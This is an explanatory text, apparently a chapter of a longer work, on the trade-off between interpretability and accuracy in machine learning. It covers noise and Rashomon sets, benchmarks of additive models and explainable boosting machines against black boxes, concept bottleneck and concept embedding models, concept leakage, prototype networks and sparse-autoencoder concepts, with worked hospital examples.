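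Crook and colleagues object to applying the argument to every domain. They say nobody has rigorously justified either the premise that Rashomon sets are usually large or the premise that large ones contain simple models. This is too harsh on the second premise, which Semenova and colleagues prove under conditions they concede are mostly hard to check. The objection about scope is stronger. The experiments used only tabular datasets, and Semenova and colleagues warn that trees of depth seven may be a poor stand-in for other models on images.

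### Noise in the outcomes

Large Rashomon sets may favour simple models, and Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that one cause of large sets is noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that no model can predict. For example, two patients with identical records may fare differently because of something that happens after the hospital has written the records.

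The argument has four steps. First, noise makes a model's loss more variable. If a model has a true error of *e* and chance then reverses a share ρ of the outcomes, its error becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e*. An error of 5% rises to 23% if chance reverses 20% of outcomes, and the variance of the loss rises from about 0.05 to 0.18. Second, this variance makes training error a less reliable guide to true error. Third, an analyst who checks models on held-out cases notices the problem and switches to a simpler set of models, such as shallower trees. Fourth, good models make up a larger share of this simpler set, so an even simpler model is more likely to do well too.

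Semenova and colleagues tested parts of this account. When they added noise to four real datasets, the gap between training and test error grew, and cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on held-out parts of the data, selected shallower trees. On 19 datasets, simpler sets of models had larger Rashomon ratios, and they proved this for decision trees under further assumptions.

The formula for the noisy error also shows that noise directly multiplies the difference between two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ, so with 20% noise a gap of 3 points becomes 1.8. More models then fall within any fixed margin of the best.

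Rudin uses this work to distinguish noisy problems, such as predicting re-arrest, where the inputs do not determine the outcome, from problems without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where they do. She accepts that complex networks do better in computer vision and language processing, which she counts as problems without noise. On many noisy problems, she writes, such networks have made no noticeable progress "because they can't". *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a contrasting example, in which a complicated function produces the labels without noise. A simple model may then be unable to come close to the lowest possible error, however much data there is.

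"Can't" is stronger than the theorems support. In the bound of Semenova and colleagues, the effect of the variance shrinks as the number of training cases grows, so a large enough dataset removes much of the reason to prefer a simpler set. The earlier example with 10¹² complex rules is noisy in this sense if chance accounts for the 10% of cases that the best rule gets wrong, yet with enough data, choosing from the complex rules is still guaranteed to give better accuracy. Predicting the next word in a text is also a noisy problem by Rudin's definition, because many different words can follow "the patient was", but large networks trained on huge amounts of text do it far better than simple models. Noise therefore favours simple models mainly when data are limited, as they often are in hospitals and courts.

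## Benchmark comparisons on tabular data

In theory, the hospital's network could perform much better than its score card, equally well or worse, depending on the data. Researchers have therefore compared interpretable models and black boxes on many datasets. Most of these comparisons use tabular data, like the hospital's table of patients, and Rudin's claim that simple models usually perform about as well as black boxes is about such data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the claim and adds that it holds even on fixed datasets, which nobody cleans or improves after seeing a model's results.

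An older finding supports the same conclusion. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on the datasets in a much-used public collection. The remaining gap could still be large enough for the hospital to notice. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and that "predictive power" is the number of mistakes a tool avoids compared with never raising the alarm. A network that makes 130 mistakes avoids 170. A score card with 90% of its power avoids 153 and makes 147 mistakes, which is 17 more than the network.

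Hand's simple models were older ones. In recent comparisons, the main interpretable contender is the generalised additive model.

### How an additive model predicts

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) learns one curve for each variable. To make a prediction, it reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

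Here *p* is the predicted probability, β₀ is a constant, and *f*₁ is the curve for the first variable. Every curve in an ordinary linear model is a straight line, but in a GAM the risk can stay flat until age 65 and then climb, or be high for both very low and very high blood pressure. Newer GAMs also include a few terms such as *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), which depend on two variables together. People can view the curves as line plots and the two-variable terms as heatmaps.

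Suppose the hospital trains such a model, and a patient arrives with the following values:

| Part of the model | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −3.0 |
| Age | 78 | +0.6 |
| Breaths per minute | 26 | +1.1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 95 | +0.8 |
| Temperature | 37.0 °C | −0.1 |
| Age and breathing together | 78 and 26 | +0.2 |
| Total | | −0.4 |

The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 40%. A doctor can see that fast breathing raised it most. If the patient had been breathing normally, the breathing curve would have contributed −0.3 and the pair nothing, giving a total of −2.0 and a risk of about 12%. The table needs no separate check for faithfulness, because these additions are the whole calculation. Slowing the patient's breathing would not necessarily cut the risk to 12%, since the curves describe patterns in past records, not the effects of treatment.

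A GAM with pairwise terms can only approximate a pattern in which the effect of one measurement depends on a particular combination of two others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small, but says they perform worse on datasets dominated by such higher-order interactions. Adding terms for three or more variables would remove this disadvantage, but a four-variable term cannot be plotted on a page.

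### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Statisticians used to fit GAMs with smooth curves. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which does well in most of the comparisons below, builds the curves from small decision trees instead. Training starts with flat curves, so every patient gets the same prediction. The program then fits a small tree that uses only age to correct the current errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. It does the same for breathing rate, using the remaining errors, and then for each other variable in turn. It repeats this cycle many times, often thousands.

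The trees for age all use only age, so the program can add them together into a single curve with many small steps, and a doctor never has to look at the trees. Fitting the variables in rotation, a small fraction at a time, matters when they overlap. If breathing rate and oxygen level carry much of the same information, a program that fitted breathing rate completely before moving on would attribute nearly all of their combined effect on the prediction to breathing rate. Alternating between them in small fractions divides that effect between the two.

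After fitting the single-variable curves, the program searches for the pairs of variables that would most reduce the remaining errors. With 30 variables there are 435 possible pairs, so it ranks them with a fast approximate test, keeps the best few, and trains trees on each pair in turn, as before.

Gradient-boosted trees, such as the well-known XGBoost, also add up many small trees that correct each other's errors, but each tree can use any combination of variables. One tree might combine age, breathing rate and blood pressure, so the sum of a thousand such trees no longer separates into one curve per variable. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, gradient-boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data. A fair test of an EBM on the hospital's records should therefore compare it with boosted trees as well as the network, since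 beating the network alone might not mean much.

### Additive models against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. Because the GAMs were modern and both sides were tuned, the study partly addresses Rudin's complaint about outdated interpretable methods and Crook and colleagues' complaint about unequal effort.

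They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. Five of the six researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier, smaller study. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, that study compared five GAM variants with six traditional models. Three of the researchers, Kraus, Weinzierl and Zschech, also helped to invent one of the GAMs tested in the newer study. Rudin says this kind of incentive distorts published comparisons, and here it would favour interpretable models, though it is no reason to reject the result.

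"No strict trade-off" means that high accuracy does not always require a black box. Black boxes could still have been more accurate on some of the 20 datasets, or even slightly more accurate on most of them. The hospital therefore could not infer that a GAM would match a network on its own records, but it would be justified in trying a GAM first.

*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) tested NAMformer, an additive model that lets users read off the effect of each variable separately. It is built on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. NAMformer performed best among the models classed as intelligible, and EBMs also did well. Neural additive models, which are GAMs with a small neural network for each curve, were only marginally better than classical GAMs and were worse on some datasets. NAMformer performed about as well as FT-Transformer, the black box it resembles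 most, and FT-Transformer beat XGBoost on some datasets.

However, this test defined "intelligible" broadly. One of the strong performers, Hi-NAM, combines readable curves with an ordinary neural network that takes in all the variables at once. If that network supplies much of the accuracy, Hi-NAM's success is weak evidence of how well a fully readable model can perform. Hi-NAM is closer to a black box with a readable component, and a doctor who looked only at the curves might miss the reason for a warning.

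### Interpretable methods against each other

The largest comparison of interpretable models so far does not include any black boxes. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used 216 real-world datasets: 137 with a number to predict, such as a price, and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They report 16 methods, but only 12 are distinct, because four were tested on both kinds of task and counted twice. The hospital can use the results to choose which interpretable model to try first, but not to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by ruling out a neural network.

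For numerical outcomes, they scored each model by *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "yes" predictions that were correct with the share of actual "yes" cases that it caught. If 50 patients deteriorate and a tool flags 60, 30 of them correctly, the two shares are 0.5 and 0.6 and the F1 score is about 0.55.

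| Method | Predicting a number | Predicting yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | First | Slightly ahead |
| Symbolic regression | Second group | Not tested |
| Additive neural network (IGANN) | Second group | No clear difference from most others |
| Polynomial formula with lasso | Second group | Not tested |
| Linear or logistic regression | Third group | No clear difference from most others |
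| Nearest neighbours | Third group | No clear difference from most others |
| Ordinary decision tree | Third group | No clear difference from most others |
| Optimal sparse decision tree | Not tested | No clear difference from most others |
| Naive Bayes | Not tested | Poor on most datasets |

*Symbolic regression* searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. It had the second-best average rank, behind the EBM, but Billa and colleagues found no significant difference between the two when they compared actual scores. It did especially well on small datasets and on strongly non-linear ones, and still performed well with many variables. On larger datasets it fell behind the other methods. Longer searches didn't improve its accuracy, so lack of time was not the main reason. The formulas stayed very short even on large datasets, and Billa and colleagues suspect that the rule for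 choosing among candidate formulas penalised length too heavily. If they are right, the accuracy lost to interpretability here is small and results from a setting, and users willing to accept a longer formula might recover some of it.

IGANN, Kraus and colleagues' additive neural network, starts with straight lines and adds curves only where the data require them. It ranked in the second group at predicting numbers and did not stand out at predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It was also the slowest to train of the methods whose training times the researchers compared, but every method ran on a single processor core without a graphics chip, which probably slowed a neural network more than the others.

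Optimal sparse decision trees come from the same line of research as Rudin's CORELS, which searches for the best small model directly. They were much smaller than ordinary trees and performed almost as well, but took up to 100 times as long to train. This supports Rudin's point that older programs use far more questions than they need, but not the hope that a better search would make a single tree as accurate as more flexible models. However, Billa and colleagues limited ordinary trees to a depth of six so that people could read them, and a deeper tree might have done better.

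For numerical outcomes, Billa and colleagues could predict fairly well which method would do better on a dataset from properties such as how close the relationship was to a straight line. For yes-or-no outcomes, no property they tried predicted this reliably. The hospital's task has a yes-or-no outcome, so it would have to train several readable models and compare them.

Even within the readable group, polynomial formulas predicted better than linear ones but had many more terms, which Billa and colleagues call a clear trade-off between performance and interpretability. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern in data on bicycle traffic from four cities. They scored each model's interpretability by combining objective measures, such as the number of parameters, with people's rankings of model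 types. Among models that were interpretable by design, the more interpretable ones predicted significantly worse, but there was no such relationship among black boxes.

Obster and colleagues found that, in one field of application, making an already readable model simpler lowered its performance. This is different from a gap between interpretable models and black boxes. Suppose three readable models account for 60%, 70% and 80% of the variation in traffic, with the simplest at 60%, and three black boxes all account for 80%. The simplest readable model performs worst, but a city could still choose the 80% readable model without losing performance. Obster and colleagues recommend choosing the more interpretable model when performance is comparable.

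### A small gap on most datasets and a large one on a few

A study by researchers from the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp measured the gap between the two groups. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets, a more explainable model could be used without losing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) gives the same figure.

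The study's results are nearly the opposite of what the popular 70% figure is used to claim. On each of 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers compared the F1 score of the best "white box" (interpretable) model with that of the best black box. The black box scored higher on 62 datasets (68.89%), and the white box did at least as well on the other 28.

The two are consistent if the popular articles count a small loss as no loss. The researchers found that the gap was small for most datasets, very large for a few, and strongly in favour of the white box for a few others. But INSEAD Knowledge gives no threshold below which a loss stops counting. It is safer to say that black boxes performed better on about two-thirds of the datasets, usually by a small margin.

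The white boxes in this study were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven elements, a limit the researchers took from psychological research on how much people can hold in mind. The study included no GAMs. It compared the white boxes with random forests, support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer, as well as trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements. Small performance gaps with such short white boxes are a better result for interpretability than the raw count suggests, and an EBM might have narrowed the gaps further.

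Chance may also explain part of the difference between the groups. A dataset of 1,000 cases leaves 250 for the final test, and a model with a true accuracy of 85% will often score anywhere from about 81% to 89% on a test of that size. The researchers used the same test cases to pick the best model of each kind and to measure the gap. They chose from three white boxes and up to six black boxes, so the black boxes had more chances of a lucky score. This can't account for the very large gaps, but it could have decided some of the close comparisons.

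The researchers then tried to shrink the gap by training white boxes on the best black box's predictions instead of on the real outcomes, as in the hospital's third route, where a simplified copy replaces the network. On average the copies did slightly better than white boxes trained directly on the data, and the improvement came from datasets on which a black box had outperformed the white boxes. The black box may smooth out noise in the records before the simple model learns from them. The copies may also have done better because the researchers allowed two extra methods for making them, so here too the better-performing side had more candidates.

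The gap tended to be larger on datasets where a straight boundary separated the two outcomes poorly, and smaller on datasets with more noise. Both findings fit the theory that noisy outcomes favour simple models. But they come from a single regression on 90 datasets with many possible explanations, some of which could look significant by chance.

### Tabular foundation models

All these comparisons use models trained from scratch on each dataset. A *tabular foundation model*, such as TabPFN, has already been trained on a very large number of other tables, many of them artificial. The hospital would give it the past records together with a new patient's record, and it would predict the outcome without further training.

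This could matter most on small datasets, where simple models have an advantage because flexible ones tend to fit chance patterns. A foundation model is also flexible, but its earlier training may help it distinguish real patterns from chance ones, so it could avoid many of these errors without being interpretable. If so, interpretable models would fall behind again on the datasets where they now do best.

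These comparisons don't show whether this has happened. Billa and colleagues tested only interpretable methods, the INSEAD researchers tested only older types of black box, and FT-Transformer in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* is a transformer trained separately on each dataset. To find out, researchers would have to run the latest foundation models and well-tuned EBMs on the same tables and report the gap on each one. If the foundation models won, it would also be worth training a readable model on their predictions, as the INSEAD researchers did with older black boxes, to see how much of the gain it keeps.

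### Tuning and the choice of datasets

A single setting can change a benchmark's result. IGANN's inventors found in their own study that it could outperform EBMs, especially on small datasets or ones with few variables. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs were often stronger. They attribute the difference to the earlier study having set the number of pairs in the EBM to zero, which prevented it from modeling interactions between variables, one of its main features.

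Interpretable models can likewise look better than they are when they are compared with weak black-box models. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, discusses a review of GAMs and neural networks across 430 datasets that concludes the performance gap between them has closed. But the typical network in the review had only 21 parameters, hardly more than a GAM, so the review cannot show how GAMs compare with large, well-tuned networks on a dataset of, say, ten million motor policies. The blog still treats the review as evidence against the general claim that insurers need black boxes to compete.

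The INSEAD researchers and Billa and colleagues both took datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, so their results are not independent. Billa and colleagues removed the artificial datasets because some follow exact formulas from physics and might favour methods that can reproduce those formulas. The INSEAD researchers kept them, and an artificial dataset built around a complicated combination of variables could easily produce one of their very large gaps.

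An average over datasets can hide the figure a particular user needs. If a readable model matches the black box on 18 datasets and falls 20 points behind on two others, the average gap is 2 points, although no single dataset has a 2-point gap. Average ranks can instead exaggerate small gaps, because a method that wins by a thousandth of a point on every dataset gets the best possible rank. A useful benchmark would list the gap on each dataset with its uncertainty.

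All these studies also keep the data fixed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* objects that in practice people clean the data and revise the measure of success after seeing a model's results. Readable models can help with this, as they did in Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, but comparisons on a fixed dataset can't measure that benefit.

### How many plots can a person read?

Many EBMs would not qualify as interpretable under the INSEAD researchers' limit of seven elements. An EBM with 30 variables and ten pairs has 40 plots, and one that used several hundred measurements, as the hospital's network does, would have several hundred. A doctor could still look up why one patient received a warning, because the contributions always add up to the prediction, but checking the whole model for mistakes would take much more work. Any performance lost under the seven-element limit therefore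 comes from requiring a model that a person can keep in mind, whereas any lost with an EBM comes from requiring only that a person can inspect the model one part at a time.

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas propose a method that searches for models that predict well and also use few variables, few interactions, and few curves that change direction. The user gets a range of models and can see how much each simplification reduces performance. A hospital might learn, for instance, that cutting 40 plots to 12 barely reduces performance but that cutting 12 to 5 reduces it a lot. Those counts are only a proxy for how understandable a model is, and they don't measure whether the remaining plots make sense to a doctor.

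Researchers also disagree on how to rank model types by interpretability. Kruschel and colleagues judged interpretability partly by examining the models' plots and ranked decision trees low, which Billa and colleagues call counter-intuitive. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that GAMs with similar predictive performance may differ significantly in the patterns they show. For example, one might show risk rising smoothly with age, and another might show it rising in steps. Each plot is faithful to its own model, but a doctor who took a sharp step at age 80 in the second plot for a medical fact might be wrong.

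### When one point of AUC matters

Suppose the hospital tests a GAM and a black box on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorated. The GAM's AUC is 0.85 and the black box's is 0.86. Pairing each patient who deteriorated with each who did not gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, so the 0.01 difference means the black box puts 475 more pairs in the right order. It could do this by ranking five of the patients who deteriorated higher, each above 95 more patients who did not.

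Now suppose the nurses have time for extra checks on the 100 patients at the top. If the five patients move from around 150th place to around 55th, the nurses check all five, and the hospital catches up to five more of its 50 deteriorating patients. If they move from around 900th place to around 805th, the nurses check the same patients as before. The AUC gain is the same in both cases. Before giving up a readable model for one point of AUC, the hospital should compare the two models' lists of 100 patients and count how many of the 50 are on each.

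## Concept and prototype networks for images

A doctor can interpret an additive model's curve for age because age means the same thing for every patient. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers, none of which has a fixed meaning like that. The same pixel may fall on a rib in one X-ray and on the background in the next, so a doctor could learn nothing from a curve that relates its brightness to a patient's risk. A readable image model needs larger units, such as "bone spur" or "red wing". Either people supply these units by labelling the training images, or a network learns its own units and people work out afterwards what they mean.

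### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* is a network layer that must express the image as human-named concepts before the network makes its prediction. Researchers built such models for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon outperformed them, which gave the impression that explainability reduces performance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea again with modern networks.

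"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes a model with two parts. The first, *g*, turns an image *x* into concept scores, and the second, *f*, turns the scores into a label, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). For knee X-rays, the model used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. For photographs of birds, it used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, to choose among 200 species. Only the training images need concept labels.

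In *independent* training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from images while *f* learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In *sequential* training, *f* learns from *g*'s predicted concepts instead. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising

label loss + λ × concept loss.

As λ gets smaller, the concept scores can drift further towards whatever predicts the label best, and when λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network.

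| Model | Knee X-rays: root mean squared error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues concluded that the bottlenecks were competitive with standard networks. On the X-rays they were slightly better, and the sequential one needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. But radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts were almost certain to be sufficient for predicting it. The bottlenecks also had ten extra labels for every training image. The network in the last row of the table is a fairer comparison, because it learned from the same labels but didn't have to base its prediction on them. It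 comes close to the best bottlenecks on X-rays and beats every bottleneck on birds, correctly classifying 37 more photographs per 1,000 than the joint model and about 80 more than the other two.

A calculation by Koh and colleagues suggests when the concepts should help. For linear models with plenty of training cases, they compared how far each model's error lies above the lowest possible error. The independent bottleneck's excess, divided by the standard model's, is at most

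((*k*/*d*)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where *k* is the number of concepts, *d* the number of inputs, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the amounts of noise in the concepts and the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, the ratio is at most 0.1. The calculation assumes that the label depends on the image only through the concepts, so it leaves out any loss from an incomplete list.

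### Correcting a concept

If the model predicts a bone spur where the radiologist sees only a flaw in the image, she can correct that score, and *f* recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error on the X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could establish this.

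The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but best once all ten concepts were set to their true values, probably because *f* had learned from true values. By contrast, a joint model with λ = 0.01 made slightly more mistakes after corrections than before.

The bottlenecks also made fewer errors than the standard network when the background no longer indicated the species. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottlenecks misclassified about 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so during training the concept appeared against many backgrounds and was harder to confuse with any one of them.

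### When the list of concepts is incomplete

If a model has to recognise reptiles and its concept list lacks "scales", its prediction has to rely on the other concepts, which may not be enough. A list is complete if the image adds little or no information about the label once the concepts are known. In information theory, this is written *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0, where *Y* is the label, *X* the image and *C* the concepts.

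Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, sorted photographs of faces into 256 classes by eight yes-or-no attributes, but gave the models only six of those attributes as concepts. Six attributes separate the faces into 64 groups of four classes each, so a model that got every concept right would still have to guess among four classes.

One remedy is a *side channel*, a set of unnamed units alongside the concepts that carries any other useful information. It restores accuracy but makes correcting the concepts less effective. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that changing the concepts in such a model had little effect on its accuracy, presumably because the final layer could get the answer from the unnamed units.

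Their own remedy, the *concept embedding*, gives each concept two lists of numbers, **c**⁺ for "present" and **c**⁻ for "absent". The network computes both from the image, along with a probability *p* that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

*p***c**⁺ + (1 − *p*)**c**⁻.

If *p* is 0.1 but an expert sees that the concept is present, she sets *p* to 1, and the final layer receives only **c**⁺ for that concept. During training, the program makes such corrections at random a quarter of the time, so the final layer learns to respond to them. With 16 numbers per concept, the final layer receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird concepts instead of one for each.

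| Task (% correct) | Standard network | Plain bottleneck | With side channel | With embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exactly one of two concepts" | 99.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Birds | 73.4 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| Faces | 26.8 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say their model is the first of its kind that does not have to compromise between accuracy, interpretability and the power of corrections. The table supports this less well than it appears to. In the first task, the two concepts determine the answer completely, but the plain bottleneck failed because its final stage was a single linear layer, which cannot represent "exactly one of the two". A four-row truth table could represent that rule and would be easy to read. On the birds, the standard network was weak. Koh and colleagues' standard network, which had a different design, got 82.5% right, so 77.1% is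 a few points short of what was possible two years earlier.

### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information unrelated to its name. Suppose the hospital trains a joint bottleneck with one concept, "fluid in the lungs", to predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient will need intensive care. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have fluid, and 300 of those need intensive care. Of the 500 without fluid, 100 need it. The best prediction from fluid alone is that patients with fluid will need intensive care and the others won't, which is correct for 300 + 400 = 700 patients.

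Now suppose the X-rays contain other signs of serious illness, and training settles on these scores:

| Patients | Fluid? | Needs intensive care? | Score for "fluid" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Yes | Yes | 0.95 | Intensive care |
| 200 | Yes | No | 0.75 | Ordinary ward |
| 100 | No | Yes | 0.30 | Intensive care |
| 400 | No | No | 0.05 | Ordinary ward |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept is 100% accurate. If *f* is flexible enough to treat the four values differently, it also gets all 1,000 predictions right. But a doctor sees "fluid" for both of the top groups and can't tell why their predictions differ. If she confirms the fluid by raising a score from 0.75 to 0.95, the prediction switches to intensive care, although she has only agreed with the model. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the hidden information, but prediction accuracy falls back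 to 70%.

This is *leakage*, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines as a learned concept holding more information about the label, or about another concept, than the true concept does. In the example, the presence of fluid gives about 0.12 bits of information about the need for intensive care, and the score gives 0.97 bits.

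Researchers have produced leakage on purpose. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on artificial data whose concepts were designed to be useless for predicting the label. Models with unrounded scores still classified the data accurately, while models with rounded scores got about half the cases right. Parisini and colleagues trained models on two concepts and the label "at least one is present". With λ at 0.01, the scores for one concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept. Koh and colleagues' joint model for birds also used λ = 0.01, so leakage may account for some of its advantage over the sequential model. However, the same λ can have different effects on different data.

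Concept embeddings leave far more room for leakage, because **c**⁺ and **c**⁻ can both vary from image to image in ways the displayed probability does not reflect. Parisini and colleagues conclude that these models still face the trade-off and favour accuracy over interpretability. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the biopsy concepts do not include spread, so the score for "tumour grade" might come to include information about it. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change that information as well.

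### How much the bird concepts explain

Most research on concept bottlenecks reports results on the same bird photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate a model could be if it used only the concepts. They gave classifiers the concepts a person had recorded for each photograph, without the image. The best classifier identified the correct species 37.5% of the time, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is over 70%. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, with some mistakes, and a network may detect degrees of a colour or shape that a yes-or-no label omits.

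The usual concept labels make the problem hard to notice. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species that species' most common labels, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, even one whose wings are hidden. These labels match the ones for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model that reported only what it could see would score about 82%. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks scored about 97%. A network can do this by recognising the species first and then reporting its typical features, and in that case the features don't explain how it recognised the species.

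Saralajew and colleagues then forced each concept score to depend on a small patch of the image. A classifier using the scores fell from 72% to 43% accuracy. Even then, models trained on the species-wide labels used the bird's head to score concepts about its body, wings and tail. In concept embedding models, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the concept score.

The small gap between bottlenecks and standard networks on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that deciding by named concepts sacrifices little performance. The fall from 72% to 43% is a better measure of the loss, although it is partly due to the short list and noisy labels, which a hospital could improve. Koh and colleagues' result on knee X-rays is more convincing because each image had its own labels, but few tasks have experts who already define the answer by ten agreed concepts.

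### Is leakage always bad?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, accepts that leakage is common but argues that some is necessary because nearly every real list of concepts is incomplete. With 22 bird concepts, a bottleneck designed to avoid leakage got 47.6% of the species right, compared with 73.3% for a model with the same concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed units.

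He also made corrections work in such models by adding a training penalty for predicting the wrong label when every concept had its true value. The model then improved when he corrected its concepts, and it predicted the concepts about as well as the leak-free model did (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939). For a typical species, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted units were also among the leak-free model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

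This is good evidence that a side channel need not make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that the model is as interpretable as the leak-free one. Most of the extra 26 points of accuracy must come from the 500 unnamed units, and the user cannot tell whether the named concepts determined the prediction for any one bird. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. But a leak-free bottleneck's prediction follows entirely from its concepts, even when it is wrong. The incomplete list only leaves the bird's true species unexplained. A hospital that mainly wants doctors to catch errors might reasonably prefer the more accurate model, but one that has to give a patient the full reason for a decision could not use it.

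### Prototype networks

Prototype networks need no concept labels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. The network represents each image region and each prototype as a vector of numbers. It finds the region most similar to each prototype, multiplies the similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each class. Suppose a photograph matches prototypes of a cardinal's crest and beak with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the weights are 2 and 1. The total for "cardinal" is 2.5. If the total for "tanager" is 1.2, the network classifies the bird as a cardinal, and the user can look at the two matched pairs of patches.

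Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of the same kind of network without prototypes. They matched some of the best deep networks only by combining several ProtoPNets, which gives the user more prototypes to check. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) argues that giving prototypes a fixed shape limits what a network can express, and proposes a design meant to keep the full accuracy of the underlying network.

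Good accuracy does not show that the matches make sense to people. The network compares vectors, which might be similar because of the lighting or background blur, but a user who sees two red crests side by side will assume that the crests caused the match. Saralajew and colleagues note that a position in a deep network's internal grid need not correspond to the same position in the image, so the highlighted patch may not be what produced the match. *This Reads Like That* (2023), which adapts prototypes to text, also acknowledges shortcomings in prototype explanations. Covering the crest and measuring whether the similarity falls would test the explanation's faithfulness, but only people can judge whether the match seems sensible.

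### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

Since 2023, researchers have also built bottlenecks without asking people to label concepts, often by having a language model propose the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga writes that these models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, citing results from 2023 and 2024. A newer source of concepts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), applied here to an image network instead of a language model. An SAE's features have no names, so in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), the researchers collected the images on which each feature was strongest and had a language model that accepts images describe what they had in common.

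An SAE can supply thousands of features, far more than a person could check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start from such a pool and keep only what the task needs. They take an image network whose weights stay fixed and train an unrestricted classifier, the "teacher", on its output. They then add features to the bottleneck one at a time. Each round begins with the images on which the current features reproduce the teacher's output worst, and looks for regions that the teacher relies on and the current features miss. Among the features active in those regions, the method adds the one with the highest

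‖**c**ᵀ*R*‖ / ‖**c**‖,

where **c** lists the feature's strength on every image and *R* is the part of the teacher's output that the current features leave unexplained. The final classifier learns to work with any number of features from the start of the list, so it can stop early on an easy image.

Stammer and colleagues tested this on six image datasets, including one of 102 kinds of flower and one of seven kinds of skin lesion. They report accuracy close to the teacher model's, using about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods that need no concept labels. If other teams confirm these results, much of the gap that Espinosa Zarlenga described has closed on tasks of this size.

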